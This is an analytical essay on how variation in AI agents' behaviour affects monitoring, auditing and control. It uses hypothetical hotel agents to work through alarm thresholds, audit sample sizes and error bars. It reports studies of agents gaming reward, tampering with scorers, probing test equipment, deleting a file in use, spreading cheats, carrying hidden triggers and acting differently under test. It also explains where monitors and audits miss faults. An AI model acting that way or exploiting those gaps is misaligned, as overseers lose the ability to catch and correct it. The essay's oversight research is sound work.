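A model can vary less and still get a higher error-incoherence score. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of completing every task, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Its average error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so the score rises with the success rate:

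| Chance of success | Variance between runs | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

An agent whose success rate rises from 50% to 95% varies far less from run to run, but variance accounts for a larger share of its few remaining errors. Both scores are correct, but one measures how much the agent's results vary and the other measures how much of its error comes from that variation.

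In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM also objected that, by the paper's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" despite making hardly any errors, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly coherent. RobertM thought most of the experiments showed coherence staying the same or improving as models got larger, and that none of them justified conclusions about superintelligent AI.

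The researchers accepted part of this in the discussion below the post. One wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. Another apologised for sloppy passages in their blog post but defended the paper. The second researcher argued that scattered errors would still be preferable because bad behaviour would be less likely to persist over time or across copies of a model. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

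Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more specific problem with the multiple-choice results. For a single question, the main measure used for those results is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. If a model gets a question right eight times out of nine, it scores 1/1, the maximum. If it is just as consistent but gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once, it scores 1/8.

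A larger model that gets more questions mostly right can therefore score as less coherent even if it changes its answer less often. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data for three model families with four other measures, such as how often two attempts disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

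This undermines the claim that larger models become more erratic on hard questions. It doesn't obviously explain the result about longer reasoning, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and lower accuracy should usually push the measure down. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can, so that result might come from the questions and have little to do with the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and would need different remedies.

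Graham and colleagues also asked 16 chat models, including Claude Fable 5, 175 short questions 20 times each. They chose questions for which a coherent model should have little reason to change its position, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Another model sorted the answers into groups with mutually incompatible positions. Depending on the chat model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. Chat models' positions on clear, serious questions therefore seem steadier than agents' results on long tasks, though the studies used different models and measures.

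### Whether any of this variation is humanlike

In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues suggest that AI might fail as people often do, "by being a hot mess", but they did not measure how much people's behaviour varies. Their only human data come from a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of various humans, animals, AI models and organisations. Rabanser and colleagues, Yagubyan, and Graham and colleagues measured only AI systems.

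The causes of variation also differ. A language model varies because of sampling and rounding, while a clerk may be tired or distracted, or may remember the last guest. Different causes could still produce similar patterns, and the link between longer tasks and more scattered errors sounds a little like fatigue. Hägele and colleagues suggest instead that small deviations accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them. Giving short requests at the end of a shift could test for fatigue. A tired clerk would probably do worse than in the morning, whereas a fresh copy of an agent starts each request in the same state.

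Comparing an agent's run-to-run variation directly with a person's would be awkward, because people remember. If a clerk gets the same booking request ten times in a row, the later answers will depend on the earlier ones. Researchers could space the clerk's repeated requests weeks apart and change the guests' names, then give the agent the same requests.

A comparison of AI agents with human clerks would need to cover which requests each handles inconsistently, as well as the total amount of variation. A clerk and an agent could both score 0.7 for outcome consistency but be erratic on completely different requests. A supervisor who relied on experience with human clerks would then check the wrong chats.

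## What overseers and auditors can infer from varying behaviour

Even a supervisor who opens the right chat has to judge whether the agent is doing anything unusual. An agent that queries the room database six times may be stuck, or this may be normal variation that occurs in one chat out of ten. The auditor can find nothing wrong in any of the sampled transcripts while the agent misbehaves in chats that nobody read.

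### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces or screen job applicants. A hotel's booking agent would probably not count as one. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to

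- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as overtrust;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
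- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on how much a system may vary. But overseers can't detect unexpected performance without knowing what to expect, so a provider whose system varies a lot may have to give them more help.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. The amended *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the amending text in *AI Act Documents*.

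### Telling a fault from ordinary variation

Suppose an agent normally makes 50 tool calls when it rearranges the bookings of a tour group, and a fault makes it repeat itself and adds 20 more. A monitor counts the calls and raises an alarm above some threshold. The operator sets the threshold so that only 1% of normal runs trigger it. If the counts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

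threshold = 50 + 2.33σ

chance of catching the fault = Φ(20/σ − 2.33)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

| Standard deviation | Alarm sounds above | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 calls | 61.6 calls | 95% |
| 10 calls | 73.3 calls | 37% |
| 20 calls | 96.5 calls | 9% |

The fault is the same size in every row, but the monitor misses most faults once normal runs vary by about as much as the fault adds. Each alarm is also less likely to be real. If 10 runs in every 1,000 have the fault, each agent will set off about ten false alarms in those 1,000 runs. About half of all alarms are real when the standard deviation is 5, but only about one in twelve is real when it is 20, and a busy supervisor might then reasonably stop checking them.

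To catch 95% of the faults, the operator would have to lower the second monitor's threshold to 37 calls, but then 74% of normal runs would set off false alarms. Real agents may be harder to monitor than this, because a few very long but harmless runs would force the operator to raise the threshold.

The monitor can do much better if the variation is a response to the request. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 mainly because large groups need more calls than small ones. Of the total variance of 400, 375 comes from differences between requests and 25 from run-to-run noise. If the monitor compares each run only with runs on similar requests, the standard deviation falls to 5 and the monitor again catches 95% of the faults. This comparison would not help if all of the variance were noise.

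Averaging helps with noise if the fault persists. The mean of 16 runs has a standard deviation of 20/√16, or 5, so a monitor that tracks this mean will detect a lasting fault 95% of the time, but only after the agent has mishandled 16 groups.

Clerk's varied greetings cost this monitor nothing, because they don't affect the number of tool calls.

### Watching for forbidden actions

An operator could avoid much of this problem by watching for forbidden actions rather than unusual ones. A rule that blocks any refund above €500 without a manager's approval works as well on Clerk as on Fixed, because it doesn't depend on what the agent normally does. Hung Dang, a researcher at the security company Cogent, tested a rule of this kind on five leading models that he had told to cheat. He reports in *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* that one fixed policy, applied when the agent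 called a tool, cut successful cheats by roughly 79%.

This is a strong objection to relying on statistical alarms for the worst actions. If the operator can list in advance the actions the agent must never take, a program can block them in every run, and the agent's variability hardly matters.

But many failures involve only permitted actions. When Fixed books two rooms for one night for a guest who wanted one room for two nights, every step is allowed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Deleting files was its job, so a ban on deletion would have made the task impossible, and a narrower rule would have required a way to tell which files were in use.

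An agent may also find a route that the rules don't mention. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity puzzles and told them, in increasingly strict terms, not to cheat. Cheating became much less common, but the cheating that remained shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the testing equipment. The models were only given instructions, and their tools weren't blocked, so a monitor might have done better. The results still show how a list of forbidden actions can leave a gap. An operator needs the rules for known dangers and the alarm for other dangers, and variable behaviour makes only the alarm less effective.

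### What three hundred transcripts can miss

The hotel's auditor reads 300 transcripts from each agent. Suppose that once in every 1,000 chats, Clerk shows a guest somebody else's address. If the transcripts are a random sample, the chance that none of them contains the leak is

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The auditor will probably find nothing, even though a chain with 100,000 chats a year would expose about 100 addresses, or one per 1,000 chats. Two such audits would both miss the leak 55% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor would need to read about 3,000 transcripts (0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05 when n is at least 2,995).

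An auditor who finds no misbehaviour in 300 runs can rule out that it is common. If the true rate were 1%, the auditor would have only about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the rate is probably below 1%. More generally, n runs without misbehaviour put the rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

All this assumes that the auditor notices the leak when it appears in a transcript. If a reader spots only half of the cases, the audit needs twice as many transcripts. Automated readers miss cases too. NIST, the US standards agency, used a program to search the records of AI tests for cheating, and its staff confirmed each reported case by hand. NIST warns that the program may have missed other cases, and that its figures are counts of detections, not absolute claims about any model.

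Fixed is no easier to audit by randomly sampling chats. If it always leaks an address on one request in 1,000, a random sample of 300 chats will miss the leak 74% of the time. Auditors can see the difference between the agents when they write test prompts and run each one more than once.

### Error bars and repeated prompts

Developers often publish a test score as a single number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that they should treat a test as an experiment, with its questions as a sample from a much larger set that they could have asked. If an agent gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

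√(s(1 − s) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. An agent that gets 90% of 300 requests right has an interval from 86.6% to 93.4%.

If the auditor never sees the behaviour (s = 0), the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the auditor were certain that the behaviour never occurs. The 3/n rule is safer in that case.

The formula also requires independent questions. An auditor who writes 60 prompts and runs each five times has 300 results, but results from the same prompt tend to agree. The number of independent results they are worth is

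300 / (1 + (5 − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt.

| Correlation within a prompt | Worth this many independent runs | 95% margin on a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | ±3.4 points |
| 0.5 | 100 | ±5.9 points |
| 1 | 60 | ±7.6 points |

If Clerk has a 90% chance of success on every request, ρ is 0, and an auditor learns as much about Clerk's success rate from repeating a prompt as from trying a new one. Fixed always gives the same result for the same prompt, so its ρ is 1 and the 240 repeats add no information. An auditor who counted the repeats as independent results would report an interval for Fixed less than half as wide as it should be.

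Miller handles the problem with *clustered* standard errors, which grow as the results within a group become more alike. His examples are groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

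*evalci* (2026) presents a software library that implements Miller's methods, including the adjustment for repeated runs. It attributes the threefold difference to sampling the same item repeatedly, but Miller's figure comes from different questions about the same passage. The size of the effect from repeated runs depends on the agent.

An auditor who can do 300 runs will get at least as precise an estimate from 300 different prompts as from 60 prompts run five times each. Repeating prompts makes sense when good ones are hard to write. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Running every question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and running it six times reduces it by five ninths. Repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

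Miller advises against turning off sampling to get steadier scores unless the model will also run that way in use. In the same case, with true-or-false questions, the variance of a single result at temperature 1 is 1/4. Of this, 1/12 comes from the choice of questions and 1/6 from run-to-run noise, which repeats can average away. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly the questions it previously got right more than half the time, and always gets the rest wrong. The noise disappears, but the variance from the choice of questions rises to 1/4, and repeats can't reduce it.

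Lowering the temperature to zero can also change the average score. If the chance of a right answer varies evenly across questions from one third to 1, the model averages 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature zero. An auditor who tested Clerk at temperature zero could therefore overestimate how well it performs with guests.

### Random faults and hidden faults

Repeating a request helps an auditor find a fault that occurs at random. Suppose Clerk has a 2% chance of cancelling the wrong booking on any request, while Fixed does so every time on a particular 2% of requests and never on the others. The table gives the chance that the auditor sees the fault at least once.

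| Agent | 60 prompts, once each | 60 prompts, five times each | 300 prompts, once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 70% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Fixed | 70% | 70% | 99.8% |

The auditor could run the 60 prompts on Fixed a million times without improving on 70%. If none of the prompts triggers the fault, it stays hidden, and the identical results may make the audit look more thorough than it was. An agent that passes with one wording of a request may still fail with another, since many agents did worse when researchers reworded their instructions.

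An auditor can improve coverage by choosing prompts by hand, for example by including group bookings, but only for differences the auditor has thought of. Anthropic similarly warns on its Alignment Science Blog that one model may show fewer failures than another in its own audits partly because the researchers didn't find the version of the test most likely to bring them out.

Fixed has a clear advantage once the auditor has found a fault. The prompt that triggered the fault will trigger it again, so the developer can study the failure and confirm a repair with a single run. For Clerk, one clean run after the repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because 98% of runs were clean before. The developer would need 149 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the fault rate had fallen below 2%.

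Variability also makes it harder to check whether an update has changed anything. Dullien (2026), in *An age of experimentation*, explains that software engineers are used to running a test once to see whether something still behaves as it did before. If the auditor gives Fixed the same 300 prompts in spring and autumn and one result differs, something in the agent or its surroundings has changed. But even if Clerk hasn't changed, about 54 of its 300 results will differ, because two attempts that each have a 90% chance of success have different outcomes 18% of the time.

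Consistency therefore makes an auditor's findings reproducible, but it doesn't make the audit complete. An auditor needs to test either agent with varied prompts, and to run Clerk enough times to tell a real change from noise.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

An auditor who can't afford 3,000 runs may be able to estimate a rare risk from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the *elicitation probability* of each query, which is the chance that the model's response to it will show a particular behaviour. A query that produced a harmless reply may still have had a 1% chance of producing a harmful one. If a model gets n queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

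1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 chats has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. But a few queries often account for most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues try to predict how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set than the one they tested.

The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Along this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor.

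Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. In logarithms to base 10, −log p has gone from 3 to 2, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast continues like this:

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest query | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |

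Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, including some with only 100 queries, it was that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled all the scores rather than only the highest.

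If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%, and that difference might decide whether a hotel uses the agent. The forecast is also based on only ten queries and assumes that future queries will resemble them, so it may not hold if the chain opens hotels in a new country. The models were versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, which are now old, but the mathematics isn't specific to them.

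This method gives the auditor a reason to prefer an agent that varies. Clerk's probability of failing on a request is between 0 and 1, so the auditor can find requests that nearly go wrong and extrapolate from them. Fixed's probability is always exactly 0 or 1, so if a test of Fixed finds no failures, it finds no near misses either, and the auditor has nothing to extrapolate from.

Fixed's developer can partly make up for this by showing the auditor the probabilities that the model still computes for each token. Jones and colleagues calculated most of their elicitation probabilities this way, without sampling replies, and Miller recommends the same approach for tests where the answer is a single token. The approach is harder to use with an agent that makes dozens of tool calls, because the failure may depend on a long series of tokens and on what the tools return. The auditor could run a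 copy of Fixed with sampling turned on, but the copy might not fail on the same requests as the original.

### When an audit reports a rate

If a model can behave differently each time, an auditor needs to report how often it cheats, not just whether it does. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Among the 20 models tested, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

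Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. The difference in cheating rates between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon may therefore be due to chance, but Gemini 3.8 Flash differs from both by far too much for chance to explain.

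A cheating rate of 4% can describe an agent that always cheats in one scenario out of 25, or one that has a 4% chance of cheating in every scenario. Running each scenario five times helps to tell them apart, because the first agent would cheat in all five runs of one scenario and the second would almost never do so.

A measured rate also depends on the conditions of the test. Kouremetis compares three audits of Cybench, the set of cybersecurity puzzles he used. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its records, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. In his own test, before he told the models not to cheat, 37.1% of successes involved cheating. These percentages have different denominators, but that explains only part of the gap. The models he tested passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the puzzles honestly, so about 15% of all attempts were successful cheats.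 That is still about fifty times NIST's figure.

The strictest instructions also reduced Kouremetis's measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. He audited 1,518 attempts, which works out at one for each combination of 22 models, 23 puzzles and three prompts. Each model's rate under each prompt is therefore based on only 23 attempts, so one or two chance differences could make a stricter prompt seem to increase cheating.

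A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic notes, so a behaviour may be more or less common in an audit than in ordinary use.

Agents that work together can raise one another's rates of cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop its spread, since most agents also copied cheats labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

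An auditor who tested these agents one at a time would have seen little cheating. Transcripts from working teams would reveal more, but each would provide less information because behaviour within a team is correlated. If that correlation were 0.5, 300 transcripts from six teams of 50 agents would provide only about as much information as 12 independent ones.

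## Whether manner can vary while commitments stay fixed

The hotel could try to avoid choosing between Fixed and Clerk by building a third agent, Host. Host would chat like Clerk, with changing greetings, jokes and pauses, but it would apply the refund rule, check identities and obey the supervisor exactly as Fixed does. Of the four kinds of variation, it would have the one in manner but none in commitments.

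This would remove much of the conflict between the two arguments about humanlike variability, but only if two premises hold.

1. Developers can separate the two layers in training, so that a change in a model's tone, wording or pacing doesn't change its rules, its values or its response to oversight.
2. People can tell the layers apart. They don't mistake a change of tone for a change in competence or honesty, and they notice if a rule changes while the tone stays the same.

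The first premise can be written as an equation. Let X be everything the hotel's rule mentions, M the manner of the chat and D the agent's decision. The layers are separate if

P(D | X, M) = P(D | X)

If the first premise fails, Host is less strict about refunds when it is joking. If only the second fails, Host behaves well but the supervisor misreads it.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude comes close to describing Host. Anthropic writes that Claude can adapt its tone and voice as an actor does, but that its "underlying values and personality should stay constant across such adjustments". Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) also quotes Anthropic as wanting Claude to be "stable and existentially secure".

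A stable character doesn't guarantee predictable decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Anthropic's constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, and the company concedes there that clear rules offer "more up-front transparency and predictability", but it relies on the model's judgement for most decisions. An agent told to treat guests fairly may hold that value in every chat and still decide two similar refund requests differently. An auditor can check a transcript against "no refunds within 48 hours" in seconds, but must use their own judgement to decide whether the agent treated a guest fairly.

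OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that people need "a clear public framework" for how AI systems should behave. According to Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), the Spec sets defaults for personality and style as well as for honesty.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Model Spec evolves into comprehensive framework for AI behavior* describes three layers in the Spec. A user can shift the tone just by writing in a certain way, but has to give an explicit instruction to change a core principle such as truthfulness. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules. The need for an explicit instruction to change a core principle helps auditors. If a model says something false because a user asked it to play a swindler in a story, the transcript contains the request.

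Microsoft published a draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, the code's overriding aim is that humans keep meaningful control over AI, and it forbids models from trying to evade human oversight. Host would need a similar commitment whatever tone it used.

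Only the Microsoft document is a draft. The company isn't yet training models on it and plans to use a revised version from 2027. Anthropic already trains Claude on its constitution. *Claude’s new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how a user got Claude to recite an earlier version, which Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed was part of the training. OpenAI uses the Spec to guide its current models, but Guo and Wolfe call it a "north star" and introduced tests to measure how well the models follow it. All three documents describe what a developer wants, so they are not evidence that the layers can be separated.

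### Whether training can keep the layers apart

In the most direct test of the first premise, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher changed only how models talked (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, 2025). They had a model rewrite the replies in ordinary chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, and trained five models on the result. They then asked the original and the warm models factual and medical questions.

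The warm models gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to about 12 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user who stated a false belief. Models trained the same way to sound cold did about as well as the originals, so the extra training alone can't explain the errors.

But the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. The change of style left that commitment intact but weakened the commitment to tell people the truth when they would rather hear something else. It is hard to attribute this to style alone, because warm people contradict others less, and the rewritten replies may have carried over some of that habit. A developer who wants a warmer agent faces the same difficulty in separating a warm style from a reluctance to contradict.

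Other researchers have looked for character traits inside models. In *Persona Vectors*, also from 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues studied two small open models using their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations over replies that showed a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and subtracted the average over replies that didn't. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and pushing the activations along it makes the model show more of the trait.

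The researchers then trained the models on various datasets, some full of mistakes. Models that moved further along a trait's direction during training showed more of that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Movement along one trait's direction also predicted other traits, though less well, so the traits weren't fully separate.

A little geometry shows what such overlap would mean for Host. Suppose warmth and sycophancy each have a direction of length 1, called w and s, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3 (an invented figure). Pushing the model 10 units along w also moves it 3 units along s. The developer can avoid this by pushing along

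w − 0.3s

which has no component along s. Ten units of this push still move the model 9.1 units along w, because 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If this picture is accurate, separating the two costs little warmth. Chen and colleagues had some success with a related method, which counteracted unwanted traits during training. But the method requires developers to know which traits to protect and to have found the right directions for them.

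Narrow training can also damage commitments that seem unrelated to it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, another 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security, the effect disappeared, even though the assistant's code was the same.

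That training taught the model to harm users, so it isn't an example of a change in manner. But it shows that a developer can't assume the effects of a small, specialised set of training examples will be equally limited. In one variant, the model gave malicious answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase, so an auditor who didn't know the phrase would have found the model well behaved.

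A model can also change during a conversation, without further training. In January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues reported in *The Assistant Axis* that three open models had an internal direction running from their usual helpful-assistant character towards other characters. In simulated conversations about coding, the models stayed near the assistant end. They drifted away from it when users talked as they might to a therapist or pressed the model about its own nature.

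Models that had drifted further were more likely to go along with harmful requests. Keeping the activations within their normal range roughly halved harmful replies to prompts designed to push the model into another character, and left performance on tests of ability about the same. Host would probably drift little in most booking chats, which are short and practical. Drift is more of a concern when a guest writes at length at two in the morning after a family death.

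The hotel can enforce some rules without relying on training. For example, a program that blocks forbidden refunds works however Host is talking. But no simple program can check whether Host told a distressed guest the truth about a cancellation fee, and the warmth training weakened truthfulness.

The auditor can test the equation directly by giving Host the same requests in a formal and a joking tone. Suppose Host wrongly waives the refund rule in 2% of formal chats and 6% of joking ones. The auditor would need about 370 chats in each tone for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. The usual audit of 300 transcripts would probably miss this tripling of the error rate.

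### Whether people can tell the layers apart

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust the personality of a GPT-4.1 chatbot while they talked to it. Eight sliders, each with five positions, controlled its decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability and subservience. Everyone used it for three tasks, talking through a stressful week, a nightmare and a problem with leading a team. They set all eight sliders at the start and could then change one after each of the chatbot's replies.

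Before the study, participants rated their trust in AI in general at 3.57 on average. Afterwards they rated their trust in this chatbot at 3.85, a rise of 0.28 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40). Jayasiriwardene and colleagues attribute the rise to the chatbot's competence and to how human it seemed.

But participants first rated their trust in chatbots in general and then their trust in the one they had just used, so the two ratings can't be compared directly. The study also had no group whose chatbot had a fixed personality, so it can't show that the sliders raised trust. The much larger experiment in six countries did compare humanlike and machinelike designs, and found no overall effect on trust.

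The study is more useful as evidence of what people notice. Fifteen of the 60 said that moving the sliders had little effect. One found that "a notch or two was not always perceptible", and another couldn't imagine what all the settings would produce together. These people had chosen the settings themselves, while a supervisor who joins a chat halfway through knows much less about why the agent is talking the way it is.

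The sliders also mixed manner with commitments. Vibrancy is a matter of manner, but a more subservient chatbot may be less willing to tell users they are wrong. People adjusted subservience, neuroticism and instability most, and engagement and decency least. The researchers recommend guaranteeing engagement, decency and serviceability by default and leaving the other traits adjustable. Leaving subservience adjustable could be a mistake if it affects honesty. The researchers measured how people saw the chatbot, but not whether its answers became less accurate at some settings.

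Eight sliders with five positions each give 5⁸, or 390,625, possible personalities. If an auditor tested 300 of them at random and found that none broke a rule, as many as 1% of the personalities, about 3,900, could still break one every time. The auditor can test fewer personalities only if there is good reason to think that manner and commitments are separate.

People also infer competence from style. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to test questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

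So the second premise looks weaker than the first. A developer who finds that warmth brings sycophancy can try to train the sycophancy out, but has no such control over how the guest or the supervisor reacts. The hotel could tell its supervisors that Host's tone means nothing, and perhaps they would learn to ignore it. These studies didn't test that, because no participant had weeks of practice with one agent.

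### A voice that never changes

Fixed can still mislead people, because its manner stays the same while its reliability varies. If it confirms every booking with the same cheerful "All done!", it sounds equally sure of the ones it got right and the ones it got wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues tested a remedy by matching the wording of each explanation to the model's confidence in its answer. People's estimates of the model's accuracy then improved, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sunnie Kim and colleagues had found something similar in their 2024 study, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool began some answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect.

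This is a good objection to fixing an agent's manner completely, but it also raises a problem for Host. "I'm not sure" looks like a matter of wording, and an operator who asks for a confident, upbeat voice may casually remove it. The guest then loses information about whether the answer is right. Words that express confidence therefore have to be grouped with the fixed commitments, and they should vary only with the agent's chance of being right. The same applies to informative pauses.

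### An assistant that jokes until the stakes rise

Suppose Host jokes in most chats but turns sober when something serious comes up, such as a severe nut allergy. Its manner changes a great deal in response to circumstances, yet most people would see a steady character, as they do in a friend who is funny at dinner and quiet at a funeral. The supervisor can also infer from the change that something serious has come up, provided that Host recognises serious matters.

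Suppose 500 of 10,000 chats are high-stakes, and Host turns sober in 450 of them. It also turns sober needlessly in 475 of the other 9,500. About half of the sober chats are then high-stakes, compared with about one in 180 of the joking ones. A supervisor with time to open 925 chats should choose the sober ones.

The 50 high-stakes chats in which Host keeps joking are the difficulty. Host has probably misunderstood those, so it is also more likely to handle them badly. Suppose it mishandles 4% of the high-stakes chats it recognises and half of those it doesn't:

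| High-stakes chats | Number | Mishandled |
|---|---|---|
| Host turns sober | 450 | 18 |
| Host keeps joking | 50 | 25 |

The supervisor sees 18 of the 43 serious mistakes by opening every sober chat, far more than the four they could expect from opening 925 chats at random. But the other 25 are in chats where Host's good humour suggests that nothing is wrong. The hotel would need a second way to find them, such as a program that flags any mention of an allergy regardless of Host's tone.

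Host's rules also mustn't change with its tone. A man might send a message full of jokes asking for his wife's room number so he can surprise her. He may be planning a surprise, or she may be hiding from him. If Host protects guests' privacy only when its tone is serious, anyone can get a room number by joking enough to keep the tone light. As long as Host refuses, it can do so jokingly and still protect her just as well.
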